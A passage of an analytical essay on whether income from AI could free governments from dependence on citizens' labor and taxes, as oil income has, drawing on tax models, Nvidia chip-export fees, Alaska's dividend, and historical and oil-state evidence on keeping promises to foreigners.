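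The Gulf monarchies come closest to doing without their citizens' labor, taxes and military service. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and oil and gas have paid for most of what the state does. The Emirates has also hired foreign soldiers. Neither country has ever been a democracy, so they can't show whether one would survive. Kuwait has a similar economy and, unusually for the region, had an elected parliament that could block laws and question ministers. The emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. Earlier emirs had also suspended it, in 1976 and 1986. But Kuwaitis had never been able to vote the emir out. The Gulf's rulers also still depend on foreign workers and soldiers, who can strike, desert or go home.

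## Whether income from AI would act like oil income

Oil lets the Gulf's rulers do without taxpayers because the state owns it, sells most of it to foreigners and collects the money directly. AI income would resemble oil income in some ways, but several of the differences would help protect democratic checks.

### Ownership, location and buyers

In most oil-producing countries, the state owns the oil in the ground and a state company sells it, so the government gets the money without passing a tax. Private companies own the leading American AI systems, and a president who wants more of their profits normally has to get a tax through Congress. This makes AI income safer for democratic checks than oil income, at least until a government nationalizes the industry. But a tax law usually stays in force until the legislature repeals it, so once Congress had passed a heavy tax on AI companies, it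 would control the money mainly by deciding how the government spends it.

Unlike an oil field, AI profits can move abroad, as Carvalho argued. This would make them harder for a ruler to seize but also harder for voters to tax, so the effect on democratic checks is mixed.

Oil money often passes through a single company, so a president who controls that company controls the income. AI revenue comes from millions of sales by competing firms, which makes it harder for a president to control. However, *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that a few AI labs, chipmakers and host governments will end up controlling the industry. A president could then demand payment from companies in exchange for official permission they need, such as an export license.

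AI's owners would have to keep replacing chips, but AI would not run out as oil does. This makes it more dangerous than oil, because a government could expect never to need its taxpayers again. A steadier income might at least spare democracies the kind of crash that weakened Venezuela's main parties in the 1980s.

The comparison with oil is more reassuring when it comes to buyers. Kuwait can sell oil to foreigners however poor its own people are, but AI companies sell many of their services at home, to households and to businesses that need customers. As long as that continues, impoverishing citizens would also reduce the income the government could tax. This protection would disappear if companies and governments mostly traded land, energy, chips and robots with each other, which *The Intelligence Curse* argues could eventually happen.

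### What people could still earn

Citizens of an oil state can still sell their labor, but under full automation they might not be able to. However, Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) shows that wages could hold up even if machines could do every job. The model assumes artificial general intelligence that can do any work with enough compute, meaning chips and the energy to run them. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes on all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may keep some of the other work, such as crafts and hospitality.

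In the simplest version, where AI can profitably do everything, output becomes

A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Workers earn what it would cost to replace them with AI. Suppose A is 1 and H is 50. When Q is also 50, workers earn half of the total output of 100. When Q reaches 950, they still earn 50, but this is only 5% of output. Labor's share keeps falling toward zero without anyone taking a pay cut.

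Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could otherwise leave for an AI-free zone and produce what they used to. The proof assumes competitive markets in which labor and compute are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, people in that zone might not be able to afford them. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that total could rise even if people who own no land earned less.

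The total can also be high while individual workers lose a lot. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, wages adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful and each new technique spreads immediately, workers' pay can drop suddenly once AI can do the last task that only they could do.

Even if wages held up, people would lose most of their leverage. In a common textbook model of today's economy, output is proportional to capital^0.4 × labor^0.6. If half of all workers went on strike, output would fall by about a third, and if everyone did, it would fall to zero. In Restrepo's model with Q at 950, the same strikes would reduce output by only 2.5% and 5%.

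Taxpayers would similarly become less valuable to a ruler. In the earlier tax example, representation was worth 0.07 to a ruler with an income of 100 from oil. It would be worth less than 0.01 to a ruler with an income of 1,000 from AI, even if citizens earned as much as before.

Restrepo's examples of work that growth depends on include policing and national security, while judicial work is among the jobs that people might keep. The lists are only illustrative, but in such an economy human judges would depend on machines to enforce their rulings, which is an uncomfortable arrangement for democratic checks.

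### Which taxes would be left

If labor's share of income approaches zero, so does the share of output that a government can raise by taxing labor. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive the maximum as

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much less people work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital's share is 40%, 9.5% when it is 90%, and 1% when it is 99%.

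Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to turn first to taxes on consumption, because people who live on investments still buy things. They estimate that American taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of GDP, and that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace them all if people consume about two-thirds of national income. If people consumed only a third, the rate would have to be 75%.

Consumption could shrink this much if a few owners had more money than they wanted to spend and reinvested nearly all of it, or if AI systems used the resources for their own purposes. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best rate is about 4% a year. Existing corporate taxes would do this badly, because deductions for depreciation and interest exempt much of the ordinary return on investment.

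The budget below uses invented figures to show the change. Output is 100 and the government raises 25 in each case. In the last column, a public fund owns 10% of all companies and gives the government its share of their after-tax profits.

| | Today | Partly automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Profits | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Household consumption | 60 | 60 | 30 |
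| **Revenue from:** | | | |
| Wage tax (25%) | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Consumption tax (10% today, then 20%) | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Profit tax (10%) | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Public fund | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Total revenue** | **25** | **25** | **25** |

Companies supply 16% of government revenue today. They would supply 32% in the partly automated economy and 76% in the fully automated one, which is about the share Saudi Arabia gets from oil. So for a long time the government would still collect most of its revenue from households, but by taxing their spending instead of their earnings.

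The partly automated budget balances only because the legislature voted to double the consumption tax, without which the government would be 6 short. A government that needs new taxes has to bargain with its legislature, whereas an oil boom can fill the treasury without a new law. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that tax systems have adapted to major economic changes before, though sometimes late. Until the tax system adapts, a president short of money would have a strong reason to look for income that doesn't need a vote.

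A consumption tax would also give some taxpayers very little leverage. Suppose the government pays someone $1,100 a month, and the person spends it all on goods that carry a 37.5% tax. The goods cost $800 before tax and the tax is $300, so the government only recovers some of its own money. If people in this position stopped spending in protest, the government could stop paying them.

### Income that bypasses the legislature

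The US government has already tried to collect AI income without a new tax law. In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Trump then negotiated in person over the more powerful H200. According to testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump asked for 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

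The 15% payment had a weak legal basis. Former officials told Export Compliance Daily (*US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions*, 2025) that the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging to consider a license application. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports (*U.S. Export Controls and China*). But a court can rule only if someone sues. Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment told NPR (2025) that he saw grounds for a challenge but didn't expect one from companies that had just accepted the deal.

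Nvidia apparently never paid the 15%. *THE AGENDA* (Bardella, 2026), citing the transcript, reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that the company believed the law and the Constitution barred the fee, and that it had paid nothing. For the H200, the administration devised a 25% tariff instead, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, who attended the interview (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*). Trump imposed the tariff in January 2026 under a 1962 law that lets presidents restrict imports on national security grounds. It can apply to chips that enter the United States from Taiwan before going on to China, so it avoids the ban on export taxes, at least in form.

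The sums are small so far. In July 2026 a US official said that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent began receiving limited numbers in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allows each company to buy up to 100,000. If both bought that many at $30,000 a chip, a 25% share of the sales would be $1.5 billion, or less than 0.03% of federal revenue.

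The way the president obtained the money is more worrying than the amount. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, warns that a government with a financial interest in exports may approve harmful sales and ask other companies for similar fees. The Constitution still forbids the government to spend Treasury money without congressional approval, so a president could collect the tariff but could not lawfully use it to hire police unless Congress agreed. Private donations can avoid even this control. Nvidia also gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom, and Bardella asks whether the White House solicited the gift and whether it was connected to the licenses.

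The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows another way for a president to acquire income. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using money that Congress had already approved to support the chip industry, mostly under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. That law provides for grants and loans but doesn't expressly authorize buying shares. Intel had little reason to challenge the purchase because it had agreed to the deal. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters.

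Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government's stake brought in no regular income. But by January 2026 the shares were trading at more than twice what the government had paid. If presidents could regularly turn subsidies into shares, they could build a source of public income without asking Congress for a tax.

### A legal claim in place of leverage

If people will soon have less leverage over the state, they could use what they still have to win a legal right to some of the income from AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their data centers, and countries without AI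 companies would receive revenue too. Cloud providers would check the companies' token counts against their own records.

The tax has several weaknesses. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to produce other goods and services, so an employer that replaced its staff with AI might pay nothing. Companies could also run freely available models on their own computers, where auditors would not see them. Small countries might face retaliation, as some did when the United States threatened tariffs over taxes on digital services. Because the tax is a percentage of the price, it would raise less money as AI got cheaper unless people used much more of it.

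Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the token tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a government that had lost this incentive could repeal the tax. It could also keep the tax and spend the money on the army, because a token tax gives the state income from AI without giving citizens any claim to it.

A public wealth fund could help with the revenue problem. Korinek and Lockwood describe public ownership of AI shares as a kind of insurance, because the shares would probably gain most in value if AI replaced workers and wage taxes collapsed. Norway's fund, built from oil income, is worth more than $300,000 per person, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. But a fund that pays the government directly has the same political drawback as oil income, since the government doesn't need taxpayers to get the money. If the fund paid dividends to citizens instead,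 the government would have to get the money through taxes, which citizens would notice.

Alaska has paid such a dividend since 1982. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund, and to reserve the principal for investment. A separate law set a formula for paying part of the fund's earnings to residents. The dividend became so popular that in a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government.

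Oil prices then collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the constitution protected the fund's principal but did not guarantee the dividend. Regardless of the formula, the legislature had to appropriate the money each year, and the governor could veto it.

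Voters could still respond, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. The legislature refused to pay for it. Alaska has no personal income tax, so larger dividends would have meant cutting services, drawing more from the fund or introducing new taxes. The dividend has since ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022. Elected politicians made these decisions and an independent court reviewed them, so democracy had not failed. But Alaskans had much less legal protection than many had believed.

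A constitution could explicitly require the government to pay the dividend. Individual ownership of AI shares might be safer still, because a government can end a yearly payment by leaving it out of the budget, but it would have to take shares from their owners. Rich shareholders might also help defend the property rights that protected their own holdings. Korinek and Lockwood call broad ownership of this kind Universal Basic Capital. They also note that a one-off tax on existing wealth can look like expropriation, and a government strong enough to take shares from AI companies' founders and give them to the public could later take them from the public.

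All of these protections are partly circular. A dividend or a share protects citizens only while something stops the government from canceling it. Courts can stop it if officials obey them, and voters can if elections still remove governments. But courts and elections are the same checks that the dividend or share is supposed to help preserve once citizens lose their economic leverage.

The circularity is only partial, because an entitlement can help people defend it. It would give them money for lawyers, parties and newspapers that they might not otherwise have. Everyone would also see a missed payment on the same day, much like a canceled election in Fearon's model, which would make it easier for people to protest together. This should make the entitlement harder for a government to abolish, but it has to last a long time to be useful. If there were a 5% chance each year that the government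 would abolish it, it would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 82% if the yearly chance were 1%.

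## Which domestic checks hold a government to a promise made abroad

Citizens can sue their government or vote against it if it cancels their AI dividend. Foreign governments expecting a share of the same income can't vote, and they may be unable to retaliate once the leading country is dominant. They would depend on voters, legislators, judges or lenders inside that country to defend a promise that mainly benefits outsiders.

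### Voters who punish a broken promise

Suppose breaking the promise would gain a leader 10 and staying in office is worth 30. If breaking it adds 40 percentage points to the leader's chance of losing office, the expected loss is 12, so the leader keeps the promise. If it adds only 10 points, the expected loss is 3, so the leader breaks it.

Courts or the legislature could still deter the leader from breaking the promise. If they would block the breach at least 70% of the time, the leader's expected gain falls to 3 or less, which is no more than the expected loss of 3. But this assumes that voters punish a failed attempt as severely as a successful one. If voters don't punish failed attempts at all, the leader might as well keep trying until one succeeds.

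With the larger gain that a lead in AI would probably bring, others would have to block the breach more often:

| Leader's gain from breaking the promise | Added chance of losing office | Expected loss | How often others must block the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 points | 12 | Never |
| 10 | 10 points | 3 | 70% |
| 100 | 40 points | 12 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 points | 3 | 97% |

Political scientists call the penalty a leader faces at home for going back on their word an audience cost. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, which grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. Because of these costs, a leader who keeps escalating is probably willing to fight.

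When a leader makes a threat in a crisis, voters can see within weeks whether the leader backs down. An agreement to share money might fall due twenty years later, under a leader who never signed it and can call it a bad deal. Researchers who looked for audience costs, the domestic penalties for backing down, found hardly any in crises since 1945, partly because voters cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the leader's words. If that is right, voters would defend a promise to foreigners only if they liked what it did.

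Voters don't need economic leverage to punish a leader at the polls. They need it if the leader loses and refuses to go.

### Legislatures and courts

The political scientist Lisa Martin argues in *Democratic commitments* (2000) that involving legislators in international agreements makes the ones that pass more credible. A leader who needs legislators' votes finds out early what they will accept, and foreign governments can see whether the agreement has support before they give anything up. Legislatures also often make agreements harder to reach. Martin's examples include the US Congress refusing to approve some foreign aid packages and European parliaments obstructing economic integration.

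After that, a legislature's main way to enforce the promise is to refuse to fund other things the president wants until the president keeps it. This threat depends on the president needing the legislature's approval to raise and spend money, so income that bypasses the legislature would weaken it even if citizens still worked and paid taxes.

To hold a government to a promise, courts need a law to apply, someone with the right to sue, and officials who will obey the ruling. Promises to foreigners often lack a law that domestic courts can apply. The United States had agreed by treaty to comply with judgments of the International Court of Justice, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts didn't have to enforce one because Congress had passed no law to give it effect.

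Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later law. In 1888, weeks before a presidential election, it barred Chinese laborers who had left the United States from coming back, although treaties with China protected their right to return. The Supreme Court accepted that the law broke the treaties and upheld it anyway. Elections, Congress and the courts were all working as usual, though the people the law excluded had no vote.

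### When several institutions must agree

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) argues that a policy is harder to change when more people or institutions have to agree to the change, and when they disagree more with one another. He calls each of them a veto player. The United States has several, including the president and both houses of Congress, while a British government with a majority in Parliament counts as only one.

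Having many veto players protects a promise only if the promise is kept by default. Tsebelis argues that many veto players will preserve the budget deficits a country is used to, whether large or small. Likewise, they would help protect shares that a foreign government already owned, but they could easily block a payment that needed a new vote every year.

Suppose three institutions each have an independent 70% chance of wanting to keep the promise. If all three must approve a yearly payment, it has a 34% chance of passing. If the government has already transferred the assets and all three must agree to take them back, the chance they will is less than 3%.

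Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, makes a similar point about debt. If a government's revenue falls unexpectedly, it may have to raise taxes or cut spending to keep paying its lenders. A veto player who blocks both can then cause a default. So many veto players are neither necessary nor sufficient for a credible promise, though Stasavage thinks they help on average.

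Many veto players might also make it harder for a country to adapt when circumstances change. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (2010) argues that countries don't have to choose between keeping policies and adjusting them, and that some are better than others at both. Foreign governments would probably want both, since nobody can write an agreement today that anticipates everything AI will do.

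Veto players don't need the leverage of citizens' labor as long as the leader respects their right to refuse. If the leader doesn't, their only protection is what the leader would lose by removing them.

### How Parliament made the Crown's debts credible

England's early Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed just under £100,000 for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders had to wait until 1628 for their money. Suing the king was little use, because he could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

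North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the English Crown's promises to its lenders credible. Afterwards, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented wealthy people, who could now veto a default. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

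This was far from mass democracy, since most men and all women had no vote. According to ECPPEC's *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote*, about 200,000 people could vote in England and Wales in 1689. England alone had about 4.9 million people at the time. One estimate, cited by the University of Warwick, is that a quarter of adult men could vote by 1715.

But the people who controlled Parliament did have leverage. North and Weingast give two reasons why kings kept to the new arrangement. Parliament's supporters had already removed Charles I and James II, so a king who broke the rules risked being removed too. Parliament also gave the new king, William III, enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. North and Weingast think the uprising against Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. An automated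 army could give a modern ruler the same advantage.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, measures how far William depended on Parliament for money. Parliament at first granted him customs revenue for only six months at a time, though James II had received most of his revenue for life. Cox calculates the share of each king's income that Parliament could cut off, discounted for the time until the grant expired. This share was 7% for James and 69% for William.

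William's income was about £2.9 million a year, of which Parliament could end about £2.2 million within a year. If he had also had £20 million a year from a source that Parliament didn't control, Parliament could have ended only 9% of his income within a year. Income from AI could free a president from the legislature in the same way.

Historians disagree about how much changed in 1688. Cox cites several who found no sharp change in interest rates or in the protection of property. Stasavage notes that England's borrowing costs took more than thirty years to fall to Dutch levels. Returns on land were also falling across Europe, so some of the decline in interest rates probably had nothing to do with Parliament.

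Stasavage also shows that it mattered who controlled Parliament. Most members were landowners, who paid a land tax to service the debt and could have gained from a default. Financiers made up only 10% to 15% of the House of Commons, but they belonged to the Whig party along with many landowners. These landowners supported repaying the debt, and in return the financiers backed them on religion and foreign policy. Between 1708 and 1710, a Whig majority raised the land tax, although most Whig members owned land.

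When a Tory ministry took office in 1710 and the party then won a landslide, shares in the Bank of England, which had lent heavily to the government, fell by 20% in about four months. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007) argues that the government's credibility was secure only from 1715, when the rival Whigs became dominant. A change of government could therefore put repayment of the debts in doubt even though Parliament had kept all its new powers.

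The Crown's lenders needed someone with power at home who wanted the Crown to pay them. This didn't require mass democracy, since most of the population had no say. Giving everyone the vote also doesn't ensure that anyone powerful wants the government to keep a particular promise.

Foreign governments would be in a weaker position than England's lenders, some of whom sat in Parliament. These governments would need allies in the leading country, such as exporters, companies with factories abroad, or officials who valued its alliances. The Whigs' success suggests these allies could be a small minority, as long as a larger party needed their support.

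### Lenders need a government that wants to borrow

Schultz and Weingast (2003) argue in *The Democratic Advantage* that liberal institutions let states borrow more by giving lenders ways to punish leaders who default. This borrowing helps such states in long contests with their rivals. A government that cheated its lenders would lose this advantage, so it has a reason to protect them.

But this reason disappears if the government no longer needs loans. North and Weingast describe medieval kings who generally repaid their debts but turned on their old sources of money when more plentiful ones appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars, a military religious order, in similar circumstances. A government with a large income from AI might likewise stop caring about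 its reputation among lenders.

### When voters would rather keep the money

People who have to pay for a promise may vote to break it. In *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, Stasavage (2015) studied borrowing by European states between 1250 and 1750. City-states where merchants held more than half of the council seats paid interest rates about 4.7 percentage points lower than other city-states. The merchants had lent the money, while other citizens paid most of the taxes that serviced the debt.

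Those citizens sometimes rebelled. After a popular revolt in Genoa in 1339, the new government burned the official list of its creditors. During a revolt in Basel in 1402, one leader proposed going to the creditors' houses to "break their letters and seals". An established assembly could be just as hostile to creditors. In 1576 France's Estates General refused new taxes to pay the king's debts, because its provincial majority saw the taxes as a transfer to Parisians.

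In *Parliamentary Culture and Public Credit*, a post for the University of Oxford, Stasavage reports that large states with active parliaments had, on average, no better access to credit than large states with weak parliaments or none.

The spread of voting rights in eleven European countries between 1789 and 1913, which Stasavage studied, provides another test. Making ministers answer to parliament eventually reduced a typical interest rate of 6% to about 5% where fewer than half of men could vote, but the same estimates imply a rise to about 7% where at least half could. Stasavage can't be sure that the rise happened because lenders expected a default. Today's rich democracies let nearly all adults vote and can still borrow cheaply, perhaps partly because many voters now own government debt through their pensions.

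Citizens living on AI dividends could have a strong reason to oppose a promise to share the money abroad. Suppose a public fund earns $1 trillion a year and pays 100 million citizens $10,000 each. Sending a fifth of the money abroad would cost each citizen $2,000. That is about 3% of the income of someone who also earns $50,000 in wages, but 20% of the income of someone with no job. So the more completely AI replaced work, the larger the share of their income citizens would gain by breaking the promise. If the dividend were $200,000, they might be more generous, though each would give up $40,000.

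In the leader example, suppose that breaking the promise *reduces* the chance of losing office by 10 points. The leader now gains 10 from the money and another 3 from popularity. If voters reward even a failed attempt, the risk that a court will block it does not deter the leader, and the promise would survive only if the court stopped every attempt. A healthy democracy could therefore be a less reliable partner than one in which a few powerful people wanted to keep the promise.

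Citizens might still support sharing if they thought it was fair, feared that a poor and angry neighbor would cause trouble, or valued their country's reputation. But foreign governments would have to rely on voters holding these views when the money was due.

### A promise made now and due later

Foreign governments would know that AI might weaken the leading country's domestic checks before that country had to keep its promise, so they would trust the promise less from the start.

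Suppose the leading country's checks have a 3% chance of failing each year, which gives them a 63% chance of lasting 15 years. Suppose also that the government will pay only if the checks force it to, and that they have a 70% chance of doing so if they last. The overall chance of payment is then 44%, so a promise of 100 is worth only 44 when both sides sign it. Promising 200 instead might not help, because a future government would gain more by refusing to pay.

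Danger can also make a government less trustworthy. North and Weingast point out that kings at risk of losing a war often broke their promises to lenders, because future loans would be useless to a king who didn't survive. A government that believed a rival was about to overtake it in AI might break its promises for the same reason.

But if foreign governments heavily discount the promise, the leading government has a reason to bind itself more tightly while it can. It could put the agreement into its constitution or give foreign governments the right to sue in its courts. These protections would depend on the same uncertain checks, but they could raise the chance that the checks, if they work, would enforce the promise above the current 70%.

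### Paying before the lead is secure

Lenders would probably lose their power first, because the government would no longer need to borrow. The legislature's control of money would weaken if AI income bypassed it. Voters might stop defending the promise, or start opposing it, even while elections still worked. Courts and other veto players would probably last longer, since their power doesn't depend on supplying the government with anything. They would fail once the officials or machines that carried out orders obeyed the leader rather than the law.

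Paying early would reduce the need for these checks. In the last example, if the leading government paid half of the 100 at signing, the agreement would be worth 72 instead of 44. Fifteen equal yearly payments would be worth only 55, because most of them would still depend on the checks.

Early payment moves some of the risk to the leading country, since foreign governments could take the money and spend it on their own AI programs. The two sides could limit that risk by exchanging a little at a time. Cox argues that Parliament's short-term grants worked similarly, because members didn't have to trust the king for long. But this stops working once one side has nothing left that the other needs. When the leading country's lead is secure, foreign governments again have only its promise for whatever it hasn't yet handed over.

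What the leading country hands over also matters. Shares in its AI companies would rise in value with their profits and, like shares owned by citizens, would be harder to cancel than a yearly payment. But the government could still freeze or seize them. In 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Chips and data centers on foreign soil would be harder for the leading country to seize, at least without force. However, chips become outdated within a few years, and owning them would give other countries no claim on what the leading country earned later.

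## How oil-funded governments have kept treaties and contracts

No government has yet had to decide whether to keep a promise to share its gains from AI. The closest evidence comes from oil exporters, which have signed treaties with other countries and contracts with foreign companies while depending less on their citizens than most governments do. If they have broken these agreements more often than other governments, that might suggest a dominant AI power would break its promises too.

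But many oil exporters have weak democratic checks, so a leader who breaks a promise to foreigners faces little penalty at home (D). The penalty abroad (F) is also small, because foreigners usually keep buying the oil. Oil can therefore lower both F and D in the credibility condition, F + D > G.

Dominance in AI would keep F low even if the leading country's people all kept their jobs, its soldiers were human and its elections were free. That country might need foreigners even less than an oil exporter does. Kuwait has to sell its oil abroad, and it needed foreign armies to drive out Iraq in 1991, while an AI leader could sell mostly at home and defend itself.

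| | Needs foreigners' goodwill | Needs little of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong domestic checks** | Denmark | A dominant AI power that stays democratic |
| **Weak domestic checks** | Vietnam | Venezuela under Hugo Chávez |

There is no good historical example of a democracy that barely needed other countries, so the evidence has to come from studies that at least partly separate the two causes.

### Joining international organizations

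Ross and Voeten, in *Oil and International Cooperation*, studied about 170 countries between 1970 and 2006. For each country, they counted memberships in international organizations that can make binding decisions or put pressure on their members, and they used a score from 0 to 100 for how far the country accepts the authority of international courts and tribunals.

When oil and gas made up at least half of a country's exports, the country belonged to 0.9 fewer demanding international organizations (roughly 3% of the average of about 31) and scored 3.8 points lower on accepting international courts (roughly 14% of the average of about 27). These estimates allow for each country's own baseline and for worldwide trends. Democracy had the opposite effect, but it was less than half as strong.

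These estimates account for whether a country is a democracy, so a lack of democracy can't be the main explanation. Ross and Voeten argue that countries usually accept such commitments to attract foreign investors and open foreign markets, and that oil exporters get both without them. Most countries let oil in duty-free because they need it. In the 2000s, state companies from China, India and Malaysia invested enough in Sudan to help triple its oil production, even though its government was fighting a civil war, faced sanctions and was implicated in massacres in Darfur.

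Mexico changed its policy toward international agreements when it began to need foreigners more. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and between 1985 and 1999 oil dropped from 80% of Mexico's exports to 10%. Over the same period, Mexico joined the world trade system, the OECD and a free trade area with the United States and Canada. The same party held the presidency throughout, so a change of ruling party can't explain the new policy, though elections did become more competitive.

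Oil exporters also bargained for one-sided terms. In treaties protecting foreign investors, they were less likely than other countries to accept compulsory arbitration at the World Bank's center for investment disputes when they were the ones receiving the investment. They showed no clear reluctance when the treaty mainly bound the other country. A dominant AI power could probably get similar terms, so foreign governments that want it to accept an outside court should insist on this before it becomes dominant.

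However, the study measures which commitments governments make, not whether they keep them. A government that signs only what it intends to honor would look uncooperative by this measure, even if it is a reliable partner. The study also estimates a single average effect of oil for democracies and autocracies together, so we can't tell from it whether strong domestic checks reduce that effect.

Michael (2025), in *When do oil autocracies formally commit to climate change mitigation?*, compared 33 autocracies that export oil or gas, so differences between democracies and dictatorships can't explain the results. Those that relied more on oil and gas income adopted fewer renewable energy policies between 2005 and 2019, but this pattern disappeared among countries with extensive diplomatic ties. Michael argues that such countries have more to lose from seeming uncooperative. This fits the idea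 that needing foreigners restrains a government even when its citizens can't. But adopting a climate policy is a much smaller commitment than handing over money, and a government with little oil income has its own reasons to develop other kinds of energy.

### Contracts with foreign companies

Contracts come closer to the AI promise because a company invests first and has to trust the government not to take the profits later. Jensen and Johnston (2011), in *Political Risk, Reputation, and the Resource Curse*, argue that breaking a contract damages any government's reputation, but that governments that depend on natural resource revenue suffer less from it. Using data from the political risk insurance industry, they found much higher risks for foreign investors in resource-dependent economies.

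Suppose a government could gain 10 by seizing a foreign-owned mine, but doing so would scare away a third of the foreign investment in the rest of its economy. If that investment is worth 60 to the government, it would lose 20, so it leaves the mine alone. If oil has crowded out other industries and the investment is worth only 15, it would lose 5, so it seizes the mine. Courts and elections play no part in this calculation, but resource-dependent countries often have weak courts, so a higher risk of seizure there could come from the weak courts or from having less other investment to lose.

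Venezuela's government expropriated 1,087 companies between 2004 and 2011, according to Ross and Voeten, including businesses owned by ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips. When an arbitration panel ruled for ExxonMobil, the government vowed to ignore the ruling, and it later left the World Bank's arbitration system. Foreign companies still made major new investments in Venezuelan oil in 2011.

There is better evidence that domestic checks matter in their own right. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that governments were more likely to nationalize oil companies when prices were high and political institutions were weak. In a VoxEU column on an earlier version, they counted 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. The result held when they compared each country with itself over time, so a country was more likely to seize foreign oil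 companies when its government faced fewer checks.

A government could agree in advance with an oil company on a tax that rises with the oil price, but some governments seize the company instead. One explanation is that the government both signs the contract and enforces it, so it can break the contract when prices are high enough that taking everything now is worth more than the income it would get by keeping the company's trust. A successful AI program would have a similar effect to a very high oil price, greatly increasing what the government could gain by breaking its promise.

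But counting nationalizations probably makes democracies look more reliable than they are. After oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, Britain and Norway introduced special taxes on oil profits. They didn't seize the companies, but they took a much larger share of the gains than the companies had expected when they invested. A democracy that regretted its AI promise could likewise tax the companies whose profits it had agreed to share, without formally breaking the agreement.

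Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied 65 oil producers between 1945 and 2005 and found that nationalization was more likely where leaders faced few domestic constraints and after other countries had nationalized. Mahdavi thinks later governments had less to fear because foreign powers were less likely to retaliate against many countries than against one. Governments may also have been copying each other. In the 1930s, for example, Brazil's energy commission cited the state oil companies of Bolivia and Argentina as models. The study's measure of nationalization is imperfect because it counts the founding of a national oil company, which a government can do without breaking a contract.

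Oil companies offer better terms to governments they trust. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* examines 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries. Governments that had more to lose by seizing a company's assets got contracts that gave them more protection when oil prices fell. As with loans, a government has this reason to maintain strong checks only while it needs the protection.

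### When gunboats stopped enforcing contracts

If the foreign penalty fell suddenly when some countries had strong domestic checks and others didn't, comparing them would help separate the effects of the penalty and the checks. *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026) studies such a change. For decades, the United States, Britain and France had used or threatened force to protect their companies abroad. In 1953, American and British intelligence agencies helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, after he nationalized the country's oil. From about 1967, military interventions by the three powers fell from roughly 2.4 a year to one, while expropriations across all industries rose from about 15 a year to 40.

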